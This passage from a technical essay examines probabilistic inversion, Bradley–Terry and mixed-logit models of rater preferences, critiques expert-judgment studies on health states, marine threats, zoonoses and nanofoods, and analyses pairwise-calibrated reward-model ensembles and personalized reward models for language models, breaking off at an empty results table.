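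Neslo calculates how this changes the utilities when a share α of raters prefers item 1. If two values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the larger averages 2/3 and the smaller 1/3. Item 1's mean utility is therefore α × 2/3 + (1 − α) × 1/3 = (1 + α)/3, and item 2's is (2 − α)/3. Both utilities have a variance of (1 + 2α − 2α²)/18, and their correlation is (1 − 2α)²/(2 + 4α − 4α²).

| Share preferring item 1 | Mean utility of item 1 | Mean utility of item 2 | Standard deviation of each | Correlation |
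|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.287 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.271 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.236 | 0.50 |

In the last row, all the raters prefer item 1. They could all have identical utilities, and they could find item 1 barely better or enormously better. The method still gives a standard deviation of 0.236 and a gap of one third. Both numbers come from the starting distribution, as does the correlation of 0.50, which arises because a simulated rater who values item 2 highly must value item 1 even more highly.

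The same thing happens at every α. IPF changes how many simulated raters prefer each item, but the raters on each side keep their randomly assigned utilities. Whether the group is split or unanimous, the gap between a simulated rater's two utilities therefore averages one third, and 19% of simulated raters have a gap smaller than 0.1.

The spread doesn't reflect estimation uncertainty either, because IPF uses only the share and gives the same spread however many raters answered. To show that uncertainty as well, the analyst would have to resample the real raters and repeat the inversion each time.

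An analyst who spread the starting utilities evenly between 0.4 and 0.6 would match the choices just as well. With 60% preferring item 1, the mean utilities would be 0.507 and 0.493, and the standard deviation would drop from 0.287 to 0.057. If a developer used the mean utilities as rewards with β = 0.1, the model would write A about twice as often as B with the usual starting distribution, where the mean utilities differ by 0.067, and 1.14 times as often with the narrower one. With Bradley–Terry, it would write A 58 times as often. The first two ratios are smaller only because the utilities are on a smaller scale, and the developer could get the same effect by raising β.

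### More than two items

Mean utilities turn out to be just as uninformative with more items. Suppose raters have compared every pair of N items, the starting distribution is the usual one, and IPF fits the shares exactly. Let w be the sum of an item's preference shares against all the others. The item's mean utility is then

(1 + w)/(N + 1).

This follows because IPF treats all simulated raters with the same ranking alike, so their utilities stay as they were drawn. The kth highest of N evenly spread values averages (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1), so an item's mean utility depends only on its average rank, which w determines.

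Neslo's results agree with the formula. In one test, 80% of raters prefer item 1 to item 2, 54% prefer item 1 to item 3, and 31% prefer item 2 to item 3. The formula gives mean utilities of 0.585, 0.378 and 0.538 for items 1, 2 and 3. Neslo's results with 100,000 simulated raters were 0.59, 0.38 and 0.54.

The mean utilities are thus the items' win totals on a different scale. Bradley–Terry values also depend only on these totals, so the two methods always rank the items in the same order. Someone who wants only a ranking or an average score gains nothing from the inversion.

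Probabilistic inversion improves on Bradley–Terry by describing who prefers what. For the first section's group with cyclic majorities, Bradley–Terry could only give all three responses the same score. Probabilistic inversion recovers the group's three rankings, with a third of the weight on each, because no other population fits the data.

The pairwise shares usually only limit how many raters can hold each ranking, and the starting distribution determines the shares within those limits, as it did for the car in Neslo's second bus scenario. Better data would narrow the limits. Du and colleagues point out that the algorithms can also match joint distributions, so an analyst who knows who gave each answer could set a target for the share of raters who prefer both A to B and B to C. If everyone ranks all the items, the share of each ranking is known, but the inversion still takes the distances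 between utilities from the starting distribution.

The method also assumes that every simulated rater answers without error, so it always produces a divided group from a 60 to 40 split. If the real raters were the leaning group from the first section, the method would report their inconsistency as disagreement.

### Bell curves and mixed logit

Neslo repeats the two-item test starting from a normal distribution, in which each utility has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The result must also be normal so that it can be compared with Thurstone's model. With δ = Φ⁻¹(α), the least informative solution has means of δ/√(2 + δ²) and −δ/√(2 + δ²), a standard deviation of √(2/(2 + δ²)) for both items, and no correlation. As α approaches 100%, the means approach 1 and −1 and the standard deviation approaches zero. Raters in a unanimous group would then have identical utilities, whereas starting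 from a uniform distribution makes their utilities differ widely.

The spread disappears only because the result has to be a bell curve. Bell curves have tails, so a few simulated raters will always prefer item 2 unless the spread becomes tiny compared with the gap. Ordinary IPF from the same start, with no such requirement, leaves a standard deviation of 0.83 when everyone agrees. Since the units are arbitrary, the fairest comparison is the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation:

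| Method | 60% prefer item 1 | Everyone prefers item 1 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF, uniform start | 0.23 | 1.41 |
| IPF, bell-curve start | 0.23 | 1.37 |
| Neslo's solution, result must be a bell curve | 0.36 | No limit |
| Thurstone's model C | 0.36 | No limit |

The bottom two rows agree because they describe the same pair of curves in different units. Model C fixes the standard deviation at 1 and widens the gap, while Neslo's solution shrinks the standard deviation. Measured by relative information, Neslo's solution stays closer to the starting distribution, at 0.86 compared with 1.35 for Model C when 95% prefer item 1.

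Requiring a bell curve does more harm with three items. Neslo proves that no joint bell curve can reproduce cyclic majorities, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, whatever its standard deviations and correlations. Under a joint bell curve, most raters prefer the item with the higher mean utility, and A's mean cannot be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Ordinary IPF has no such restriction, which is its clearest advantage over Thurstone's model.

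Mixed logit can also represent a group with cyclic majorities if people's scores may vary freely enough. Its main advantage over probabilistic inversion is that it allows for random errors by individuals. *Flexible Mixed Logit with Posterior Analysis* (Richter and Weeks, 2016) uses a version in which people differ both in their tastes and in how random their choices are, to estimate what consumers would pay for a more resilient electricity grid. With several answers from each person, such a model can in principle distinguish a divided group from a leaning one, but this requires assumptions about the shape of the errors and how tastes vary. Inversion avoids Neslo's objection to mixed logit because the dependence between utilities emerges from the fit. However, the two-item test shows that the fit can produce a correlation of 0.50 when the answers contain no information about it.

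### The case for a uniform start

Du and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing the plume, that there is no guidance on choosing the starting distribution. One must be chosen, because comparisons alone never produce utilities. The argument for the usual starting distribution is that it treats all items alike, and that IPF then adds as little as possible beyond what the raters said.

Requiring the resulting utilities of different items to be independent adds a claim about the raters that their choices do not imply, although analysts often assume independence because it seems neutral. In Neslo's comparison, when 90% of raters prefer item 1, IPF's solution has a relative information of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.27. Forcing independence raises the relative information to 0.57.

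That is a good argument against imposing independence, but it doesn't show that the correlation of 0.27 is real. Relative information is measured against the uniform starting distribution, and a different start would give a different correlation. The uniform start also treats the utilities of different responses as independent, which is wrong for two paraphrases of the same answer. An analyst who knows that two responses are near-copies would do better to start with simulated raters who value them about equally.

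A sensible approach would be to run the inversion from several starting distributions and report only the results that stay roughly the same. For two items, the only such result would be the preference share, which the analyst already knew. For three or more, the stable results may include a useful limit on how many raters hold a particular ranking. The distances between utilities would change with the starting distribution, and no number of extra comparisons between the same items would determine them.

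## Predicting preferences for new items and testing the prediction

Reward models have to score responses that nobody has rated, so a method that only gives a distribution of utilities for a fixed list of responses can't replace one. Risk analysts extend such methods to new items by describing each item by its attributes and recovering how much weight different raters give to each attribute. This model also predicts choices that the analysts didn't use to fit it, so they can test it against those choices.

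### From items to attributes

Let cᵢⱼ be item i's score on attribute j. Rater s gives attribute j the weight ωₛⱼ, and values the item at

uₛ(i) = ωₛ₁cᵢ₁ + ωₛ₂cᵢ₂ + … + ωₛₘcᵢₘ.

The weights are positive and usually must sum to 1. An item's attribute scores are the same for all raters, but the weights vary by rater. The inversion works as before, except that the analyst draws attribute weights for each simulated rater and calculates the utilities from them.

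Suppose responses have two attributes, accuracy and brevity, each scored from 0 to 1. Response A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, and response B scores 0.6 and 0.7. A rater who gives accuracy a weight of w and brevity a weight of 1 − w prefers A if w is above 4/7, or 0.57. If the starting distribution spreads w evenly from 0 to 1, 43% of the simulated raters prefer A. To raise this share to 60%, IPF counts each of these raters 1.4 times and each of the others 0.7 times.

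Suppose a new response C, which nobody has rated, has scores of 0.8 and 0.5. Raters with w below 2/3 prefer it to A, and raters with w above 1/2 prefer it to B. The model predicts that 53% would prefer C to A and 65% would prefer C to B. These figures depend partly on the starting distribution. The observed 60% is only enough to conclude that at least 40% prefer C to A, because anyone who prefers B to A gives accuracy a low enough weight to prefer C to A as well. Comparing other pairs would narrow the range, since each pair shows how many raters lie on either side of another value of w.

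All this assumes that the list of attributes includes everything important, and that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on another. The second assumption fails easily, since brevity is worth little in a wrong answer. Neslo and Cooke point out that the analyst can add interaction terms, such as a weight times accuracy times brevity, and run the inversion in the same way. Each interaction adds a weight to recover, so including all 15 pairs of six attributes raises the number of weights from six to 21.

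Neslo and Cooke object to asking raters for their weights directly because people choose between health states, not attributes, and because the weight someone gives to "usual activities" depends on whether "self-care" is a separate item on the list. Asking directly also produces no choices to test the weights against.

### Five levels of validation

Neslo distinguishes five levels at which an analyst can test such a model:

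| Level | Question | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logical consistency | Are the answers free of cycles, reversals and choices that the model rules out? | Whether the model describes the answers well |
| 2. Rationality | Could some population of consistent raters have produced the data? | Whether the attributes explain anyone's preferences |
| 3. In-sample fit | Does the attribute model reproduce the data used to fit it? | Whether it has also fitted noise |
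| 4. Out-of-sample prediction | Does a model fitted to part of the data predict the rest? | Whether it works for other raters and items |
| 5. Fresh raters and items | Does it predict what new people prefer among new items? | Whether it works for people and items unlike those tested |

A developer needs the fifth level, because the trained system will produce new responses for new people. The fourth level is a weaker test than it sounds, because its strength depends on what the analyst holds out. In the applications below, analysts mostly held out some of the ranks that the same raters had given to the same items.

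| Application | Raters | Items | Attributes | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health states | 19, of whom 13 were consistent | 17, in five overlapping sets of five | 6 | Ranks that under 30% of raters gave |
| Threats to marine ecosystems | 64, and 102 in a later version | 30, of which raters ranked the worst five | 5 | Fifth places |
| Animal-borne diseases | 11, and 29 in a follow-up | Invented diseases, in overlapping sets of seven | 9, then 7 | Ranks that fewer than three raters gave (first study) |
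| Foods containing nanomaterials | 21 | 26, of which raters ranked the five safest and five riskiest | 10 | Some of the ranks, then new products judged by new experts |

### Health states

The six attributes in the health-state study are mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, anxiety and cognitive functioning. For every state in every set, Neslo and Cooke calculated the share of raters who put it first, second and so on. They compared these shares with the fitted shares using R², the fraction of the variation in the observed shares that the fitted shares explain.

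| Model | Raters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of attributes | All 19 | 0.896 |
| Weighted sum of attributes | 13 consistent | 0.964 |
| A free utility for each state, no attributes | 13 consistent | 0.999 |

(For the first figure, Neslo's thesis prints 0.906.)

Neslo and Cooke's selection of raters guarantees the conclusion they draw from the last figure, that the population "can be modeled as rational in the sense of Savage". The 13 raters are those who ranked every repeated pair in the same order each time. Each rater's five rankings can therefore be joined into one ranking of all 17 states, and 13 simulated raters with those rankings would reproduce the data exactly. Fitting free utilities to all 19 raters would have tested this conclusion, because the fit could have failed.

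The 0.999 is still a useful benchmark. Free utilities fit almost perfectly, so the drop to 0.964 must come from the weighted sum. That drop looks small, but both figures measure fit to the data used to fit the model. The plots also omit any rank that nobody gave to a state. For all 19 raters, that removes 16 of the 125 possible combinations of state and rank. If the R² omits them too, it doesn't directly penalize the model for placing raters there.

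For the fourth level, Neslo and Cooke fitted the model to the ranks that more than 30% of the raters gave and used it to predict the less popular ones. The individual predictions were poor, though their averages agreed with the observed shares. Neslo and Cooke call the result "not overwhelming". The averages are easy to match because each state's rank shares add up to 100%. If the model fits the popular ranks, its total for the remaining ranks will be correct even if it divides that total badly among them.

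They suggest that raters were less discerning about the states they ranked low. The size of the panel is another likely reason. With 13 raters, each person accounts for about eight percentage points, and an unpopular rank is one that three or fewer people gave. No model could predict the observed shares of such ranks closely, because if a rank's true share is 15%, there is a 12% chance that nobody on the panel gives it and a 31% chance that three or more people do.

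Neslo and Cooke report that free utilities predicted the same unpopular ranks better than the attribute model did, so noise doesn't explain everything. This suggests that the model's weighted sum misses something about how people value health states. However, free utilities can't predict preferences for a state that nobody has ranked.

Neslo also tried the reverse split, fitting the unpopular ranks and predicting the popular ones. This worked much better, but partly because each state's counts must add up to the number of raters. In the first set, for example, one of the 19 raters put the fifth state second, one put it third, three put it fourth and the other 14 put it last. A model that matches the first three counts must have the other 14 raters put the state either first or last.

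The recovered weights were not stable either, so which attribute appears to matter most to these raters depends on the rankings used in the fit. Pain was the most important attribute in most of the sets when Neslo fitted them separately, but self-care came first when he fitted them together. Fitting only the first places also gave different weights from fitting only the last places.

### Marine ecosystems

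Teck, Halpern and colleagues (2010), in *Using expert judgment to estimate marine ecosystem vulnerability in the California Current*, asked 102 experts to rank the five worst of 30 hypothetical threats, such as invasive species and recreational fishing. Each threat had scores for its spatial extent, its frequency, the number of food chain levels affected, the percentage change in the ecosystem and the recovery time. Only 15 experts gave first place to a threat that another threat matched or exceeded on every criterion. About 78 would have done so if they had chosen at random, so most of the experts were using the criteria.

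The paper concludes that experts primarily considered percentage change, with a weight of 0.67, and effects on the food chain, with a weight of 0.22. Spatial extent had a weight of 0.06. But how much a weight matters depends on the scale of the variable it multiplies. Kurowicka and colleagues give the example of a disease's speed of spread, whose weight would have to change if the analyst measured it in weeks instead of days. In Neslo's version of the marine model, percentage change runs from 0.05 to 0.75, while spatial extent is a logarithm that runs from 2.3 to 15.4. Teck and colleagues seem to use the same scales, judging by the size of their scores. If so, going from the lowest value to the highest adds 0.47 to a threat's score for percentage change and 0.80 for spatial extent, so spatial extent can affect the score more despite its smaller weight.

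The weights were similar across the two groups of experts. Teck and colleagues gave 66 experts a survey about coastal ecosystems and the other 36 a survey about offshore ones. The two versions had identical scores but different names for eight of the threats. Percentage change got a weight of 0.65 in one group and 0.62 in the other. A new panel of marine scientists would probably produce similar weights.

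The held-out test is less convincing. Teck and colleagues fitted the model to the first four places and predicted the fifth. They report good predictions, with a mean difference of 0.001 between the predicted and actual shares. That figure would be close to zero for almost any model, because the errors cancel out when both sets of shares add up to 100%.

In Neslo's analysis of 64 experts, the model predicted that 23% would rank shipwrecks fifth, but 3% did. The model gave nine other threats no chance of coming fifth, yet they received 30% of the fifth places. Neslo says the model predicts fifth places "reasonably well", and the predicted and actual shares have a correlation of 0.60 across the 17 threats listed. But the predictions miss by an average of 4.1 percentage points, more than the 3.7 points from assuming that each threat's share of fifth places equals its share of fourth places.

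The scores for coastal engineering had two peaks, which Neslo takes as a sign of two distinct groups of experts. This suggests that a distribution of weights could reveal groups that a single score would hide. The peaks might also come from the fitting, so the next step would be to look for the two groups in the experts' own rankings.

### Animal-borne diseases

In the first Dutch study, by Kurowicka and colleagues, 11 experts ranked invented diseases by severity, using nine attributes such as death rate and economic damage. The weighted sum reproduced the rank shares in a single set of seven diseases to within a few hundredths. When the researchers combined five sets, some shares were off by about 0.2, or roughly two of the 11 experts. For the held-out test, they fitted one set using only 10 of its 35 rank shares, those that at least three experts supported. The diseases' average scores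 hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that the model predicts the remaining shares reasonably well. They say this version had the smallest errors of those they tried with fewer constraints, but their table shows smaller errors for a version that used 30 of the shares. They don't state the units of these errors, so it is hard to tell how good the predictions were.

Havelaar, van Rosse and colleagues (2010), in *Prioritizing Emerging Zoonoses in The Netherlands*, repeated the exercise with 29 risk managers, infectious disease specialists and students. When asked to rank the seven attributes directly, the panel put transmission between humans first, but the inversion gave it only about half the weight of the death rate. Havelaar and colleagues correctly report that the correlation of 0.46 between the two sets of results is not significant. With only seven attributes, though, even a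 correlation of 0.7 would not be significant, so this does not show that the methods disagree.

Both studies discarded some sets of diseases because the raters' rankings were not significantly different from random. Kurowicka and colleagues dropped one set of six, and Havelaar and colleagues dropped two of five. But that test measures only agreement, so careful raters who disagree can fail it too. Havelaar and colleagues had some evidence that their panel was careful, because when members ranked one of the other sets again after two weeks, only 6% of the positions shifted by two or more places. The discarded sets may therefore have contained real disagreement, which is what the inversion is supposed to measure. Removing them also makes the fit look better than it would with every set included.

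Havelaar and colleagues then used the average weights to score 86 real pathogens, and the H5N1 strain of avian influenza scored highest. On its website, the Dutch public health institute RIVM lists the ability to evaluate future threats as an advantage of the system. Attribute models make this kind of extrapolation possible, but the panel ranked only invented diseases. Asking its members to rank a sample of the real ones, described by the same attributes, would have been an easy way to test the extrapolation.

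### Foods containing nanomaterials

The food study came closest to testing what a developer needs to know. Neslo fitted a model to 21 experts' rankings of 26 hypothetical products, using attributes such as particle size and solubility. Separate models for safe and risky products fitted the rankings better than one model for both. Solubility had a weight of 5% for safe products and 10% for risky ones, which suggests that the experts applied different standards to the two groups. A single weighted sum can't represent that difference, even if every expert is perfectly consistent.

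Neslo tried three ways of splitting the rankings into a part for fitting and a part for testing. He chose one because it fitted its own data perfectly, although it gave the worst predictions of the three. Choosing on that basis defeats the purpose of holding data out.

Three groups of new experts tested the model at a workshop in May 2010. They designed new products, some meant to be safe and some unsafe, and scored them on the ten attributes. Neslo calculated each product's safety from several versions of the model, and the groups then said whether the resulting order matched the one they had in mind. The best version placed nine of the 12 products correctly, while a model that weighted every attribute equally placed six.

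The model did better than equal weights, which is encouraging. Teck and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and others showing that equal weights often do nearly as well as more elaborate schemes. But a model that got half the products right on average would get nine or more out of 12 about 7% of the time, and trying several versions makes a lucky result more likely. The experts also judged the match after the scores had been calculated, so the model's order may have influenced their judgments. Products designed to be clearly safe or unsafe should also be easier to rank than typical ones, yet the model gave them all similar scores. Neslo thinks the model probably left out some of what the experts had considered.

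### Comparing the method with its rivals

The four applications show that a weighted sum can describe much of how small panels rank items, but they provide little evidence that it predicts well. The comparisons with equal weights and free utilities can't show whether probabilistic inversion predicts better than Bradley–Terry or mixed logit on the same held-out choices.

Those models can also score unseen items. In a Bradley–Terry model, an analyst can compute each item's score from its attributes c₁, c₂, … as β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + …, with the same β's for everyone. Mixed logit lets the β's vary from person to person. A neural reward model resembles this Bradley–Terry model, except that the network learns the attributes itself.

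A fair test would hold out some raters and some items separately, so that a failure could be traced to one or the other. It would fit all the models to the remaining data and compare their log loss on the held-out choices. Inversion gives a choice zero probability if none of its error-free simulated raters would make it, so the log loss is infinite if even one real person does. The marine model would have failed in this way on nine of the threats. Bradley–Terry and mixed logit avoid the problem because they give every choice a nonzero probability.

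The test would also need far more data. With 12 independent items, a success rate of 75% has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. With 1,000 independent choices, the standard error would be 1.4 points, small enough to detect a modest difference between two models.

An item's average utility depends only on the average weights, so predicting average scores would not show how useful the distribution of weights is. Both the marine scores and the 86 pathogen scores came from the average weights.

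A better test would use some of a new rater's answers to predict the rest. In the example with accuracy and brevity, 65% of the simulated raters prefer C to B. This includes everyone who prefers A to B, but only one in eight of those who prefer B to A. A Bradley–Terry model with a single set of scores has to make the same prediction for both groups.

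## Training several reward functions to match the raters' split

The main obstacle to using probabilistic inversion on language-model responses is that the weights apply only to the responses being ranked. A developer who knows how many simulated raters hold each ordering of ten responses still can't predict how those raters would rank ten new responses to the next prompt. The number of possible orderings is a smaller problem. Ten responses have 3.6 million, but IPF needs only a sample of simulated raters, and some set of 46 orderings can always match feasible shares on all 45 pairs.

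Treating every response in a dataset as one long list doesn't work either. Suppose 1,000 prompts have two responses each, and 63% of raters side with the majority on the average pair. The usual starting distribution draws utilities independently, so a simulated rater sides with the majority on about half of the pairs. Reweighting the simulated raters can match the real group only if at least one of them sides with the majority on at least 63% of the pairs, and the chance of drawing such a rater is about 1 in 10^16.

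The attribute models in the previous section avoid this problem because a simulated rater who values brevity values it on every prompt. But someone has to choose the attributes and score every response on them, whereas a reward model learns what matters from the text. No published reward model appears to use IPF or PARFUM directly. The closest equivalent trains several reward functions and weights them so that they split the way the raters do.

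### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues call this property pairwise calibration. They use an ensemble, a set of reward functions r₁, …, rₖ with weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1. For a prompt x and responses A and B, the ensemble's predicted share for A is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

p̂ = Σⱼ αⱼ × 1[rⱼ(x, A) > rⱼ(x, B)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If p* is the true share of raters who prefer A, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p*)² is at most ε. The average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses from the language model before reward training.

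Probabilistic inversion imposes the same requirement. If simulated rater s has weight wₛ and utilities uₛ, IPF looks for weights such that

Σₛ wₛ × 1[uₛ(A) > uₛ(B)] = p*.

If reward functions replace the simulated raters, this becomes perfect pairwise calibration, with ε = 0. To match the 60 to 40 split in the first section, a function that scores A higher could have a weight of 0.6 and one that scores B higher a weight of 0.4.

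| | Probabilistic inversion | Pairwise calibration |
|---|---|---|
| What receives the weights | Thousands of simulated raters | A few reward functions |
| Items covered | A fixed list, or items with scored attributes | Any text |
| Target | An exact match on every pair | A small average squared error |
| Choice among solutions that fit | The one closest to the starting distribution | No rule |

The missing rule matters because different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair of three responses, A, B and C. Two reward functions with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A fit perfectly, but so do six functions with all six possible rankings. If the developer trains a separate language model hard on each function and picks one of the models at random for each request, B almost never appears with two functions but appears a third of the time with six. IPF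 would produce the six, because its usual starting distribution makes all rankings equally likely. With pairwise calibration, the result depends on the details of training.

If each prompt has only two responses, an ensemble can match the raters' split even if its functions don't resemble any real rater. For example, an ensemble could give half its weight to a function that always sides with the majority, and divide the rest among functions that do so only when the majority exceeds some threshold, with thresholds spread evenly from 50% to 100%. On a pair with a 70% majority, the first function contributes 50 percentage points and the others 20, so the ensemble predicts exactly 70%. It matches the split on every other pair in the same way. But a function with an 80% threshold sides with majorities above 80% and against smaller ones, which no real rater is likely to do. Halpern and colleagues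 say that each function in a calibrated ensemble has a "coherent viewpoint". This may be true in practice because networks learn broad patterns from text, but the definition of calibration doesn't guarantee it.

### What the theorems guarantee

Halpern and colleagues first prove that a perfectly calibrated ensemble can be very hard to find. No algorithm can always find one in time polynomial in m, the number of responses, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even with a single prompt and the exact share for every pair of responses. Such an algorithm could also be used to test whether shares lie inside the linear ordering polytope, which would be enough to solve the known hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backward. The difficulty comes from prompts with many responses. With two responses per prompt, the thresholds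 above give a solution immediately.

About 1/(4ε) functions are enough for an approximate solution with a squared error of at most ε. The proof draws k raters at random, assigns each a reward function that reproduces their choices, and weights the functions equally. The predicted share on any pair is then the result of polling k people, so its variance is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since random draws achieve this on average, at least one draw does at least as well. Twenty-five functions give an ε of 0.01, or a typical miss of ten percentage points, and halving the miss takes 100 functions. With eight functions, the number used in the experiments below, the typical miss could be as large as 18 points. The theorem shows that such an ensemble exists but not how to find it.

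The third theorem deals with extreme functions, which might favor responses that most people reject. Halpern and colleagues measure how often a function disagrees with a random rater on a random pair. They call the function an outlier if this rate exceeds β times the lowest rate any function could achieve, plus (β + 1)√ε. If β is at least 2, outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. The developer can remove them without new data, and the remaining ensemble's error is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

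This guarantee is weak when raters often disagree. If 26% of raters are in the minority on the average pair, as in one of the datasets below, every function disagrees with a random rater at least 26% of the time. With a perfectly calibrated ensemble and β = 3, functions that disagree with raters more than 78% of the time could hold half the weight, and the error after removing them could reach 0.25. Predicting an even split on every pair would never give an error above 0.25. With β = 4, the cutoff rises to 104%, so no function could count as an outlier.

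The last theorem says that an ensemble that fits enough training pairs will also fit new ones. With N pairs and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every ensemble of k functions differs from its expected value by at most

√(2d′ ln(eN/d′)/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where d′ = 20(d + 1)k ln(2(d + 1)k).

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the reward functions are. For functions that compute a weighted sum of ℓ features of the text, d is at most ℓ. The gap shrinks slowly as N grows. With only 100 features, eight functions and 263,256 pairs (the size of the largest dataset below), the first term is about 1.3, but a squared error can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the experiments, so the evidence has to come from held-out prompts.

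Having few raters adds noise to the measured error. With n raters per pair, the noise raises the error by p*(1 − p*)/n on average. For a 60 to 40 split and four raters, this is 0.06, even if the ensemble is perfect. The average increase is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't change which one has the lowest expected error.

### Training one function at a time

Optimizing all the functions and weights together would take too much computation, so Halpern and colleagues add one function at a time:

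1. Take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score, and train it so that σ(r(A) − r(B)) is close to the observed share for A.
2. For each training pair, subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed one. The difference is the residual.
3. Train a new reward function, from the same starting model, to fit the residuals.
4. Recalculate all the weights to minimize the squared error, and return to step 2.

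Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B. The first function scores A higher, so the ensemble predicts 100% and the residual is −0.4. Because σ can't go below zero, fitting the second function to this residual pushes it strongly toward B. Step 4 then gives the functions weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which reduces the error to zero.

When all raters and the first function prefer A, the printed formula gives a residual of zero. Fitting σ to zero then pushes the next function toward B, even though no rater prefers B. Presenting the better response first in half of the pairs would largely cancel this effect.

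The stagewise method creates a new reward function when the existing ones can't match the raters' split, whereas IPF can only reweight the simulated raters it already has. The stagewise method may still miss the best ensemble because it never retrains earlier functions.

### The experiments and their baseline

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward functions on each of four datasets, starting from the language model Llama 3 8B. The last column below, which isn't in their paper, shows how large the majority would be on average if every rater tossed a coin.

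| Dataset | Judgments from | Pairs | Raters per pair | Average majority | Majority from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 69% |
| PersonalLLM | AI reward models | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 62% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 72–73% |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | 64% or more |

(HelpSteer2 has two responses for each of about 11,000 prompts, so 21,000 is probably the number of responses.)

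In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the majorities are at most barely larger than coin tosses would produce. Ties may be part of the reason. Halpern and colleagues say they exclude ties from MultiPref, but they also list preference fractions of 25%, which is too small for a majority, so they may still have divided by all four raters. Even so, with three or four raters per pair, much of the observed split depends on who happened to answer.

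On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four functions had a lower squared error than any single deterministic reward function could achieve, and the improvement leveled off at about six functions. The paper plots these errors but doesn't give their values.

The baseline is too easy to beat. Halpern and colleagues treat a single reward function as predicting that either everyone or nobody prefers A. For a 60 to 40 split, its error is at least 0.4² = 0.16, while predicting 50% gives an error of only 0.01. In general, if the majority share is q, the best deterministic prediction has an error of (1 − q)² and an even split has an error of (q − 0.5)². The even split's error minus the deterministic one is q − 0.75, so predicting 50% every time has a lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%. By the averages in the table, this is true of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. An ensemble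 could predict 50% every time by giving half the weight to any reward function and half to its exact opposite, without learning anything about the responses.

A Bradley–Terry model would be a fairer baseline, because it outputs a probability. If 60% of raters prefer one response, a score gap of 0.405 predicts that share with zero error. Neither the preprint nor a summary of the work by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, compares the ensemble with that probability. Step 1 of the training procedure already fits such a model, σ(r(A) − r(B)), to the observed shares, so reporting its error would have required no extra training.

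In principle, an ensemble can fit the raters' split better than a flexible enough Bradley–Terry model only when raters compare three or more responses to the same prompt, for example when the majority preferences form a cycle. When a prompt has only two responses, the Bradley–Terry model can already match any share strictly between 0% and 100%. PersonalLLM is the only one of the four datasets with many pairs per prompt, about 25, and its raters are AI models.

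The ensemble might still be more useful for training, even if its predictions were no better. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, training on a single score turned the first section's 60 to 40 split into 98% for A. With an ensemble, the developer can train one language model on each function and use the models in proportion to the functions' weights. This keeps the split near 60 to 40 if each function clearly separates A from B. Pairwise calibration doesn't ensure that separation, because it depends only on which response each function scores higher. If each function separates the two responses by only 0.1, the models together write A 55% of the time.

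Halpern and colleagues also tested whether the functions differ. They had each function rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and concluded from the correlations between the rankings that the functions are distinct. The functions were most alike for Reddit TL;DR. In hand-picked examples, such as a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, the functions chose cautious answers that differed mainly in tone and emphasis. But functions trained on noisy residuals would differ too, so these differences don't show that each function represents some of the raters.

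### What rater identities add

The ensemble's training data don't record who gave each answer. Other methods use this information, either to train a reward function for each group of raters or to adapt one to each person. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, that small groups provide too little data, and that personalization may create echo chambers. But without rater identities, a developer can't tell which answers came from the same person, and so can't predict what a particular user will prefer.

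*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, VPL. An encoder network takes several of a rater's comparisons and produces a distribution over z, a short list of numbers that summarizes the rater's taste. The reward model scores responses given z, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses those scores to predict the rater's other choices. The encoder estimates a new user's z from their answers to a few comparisons. VPL's only requirement beyond those of ordinary training is several comparisons from the same person.

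Raters' choices don't determine the unit of utility, so different values of z can produce rewards on very different scales. Poddar and colleagues replace each raw reward with the average probability that the response would beat the others, which always lies between 0 and 1. This scaling is only a convention, like Cooke's two reference points, but it makes training more stable.

VPL can also fail without any obvious sign, because the reward model may learn to ignore z. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this by reversing all of a rater's choices to simulate someone with opposite tastes. If the encoder's output barely changes, z contains no information about the rater.

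Most of the newer methods use the weighted sum from the previous section, with separate weights for each user, but have a network learn the attributes. LoRe fits each user's weights separately. PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a shared set of starting weights that can adapt to a new user with one small adjustment. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates a distribution for each user instead of a single point.

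Both 2026 papers compare these methods with a Bradley–Terry model trained on everyone's choices together. The table gives the percentage of individual choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over people in the training data and new people. The TL;DR figures are for 150 training pairs per person. The two papers used different underlying models, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

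| Method | PRISM (Cai) | TL;DR (Cai) | PRISM (Lee) | TL;DR (Lee) | PersonalLLM, most diverse (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
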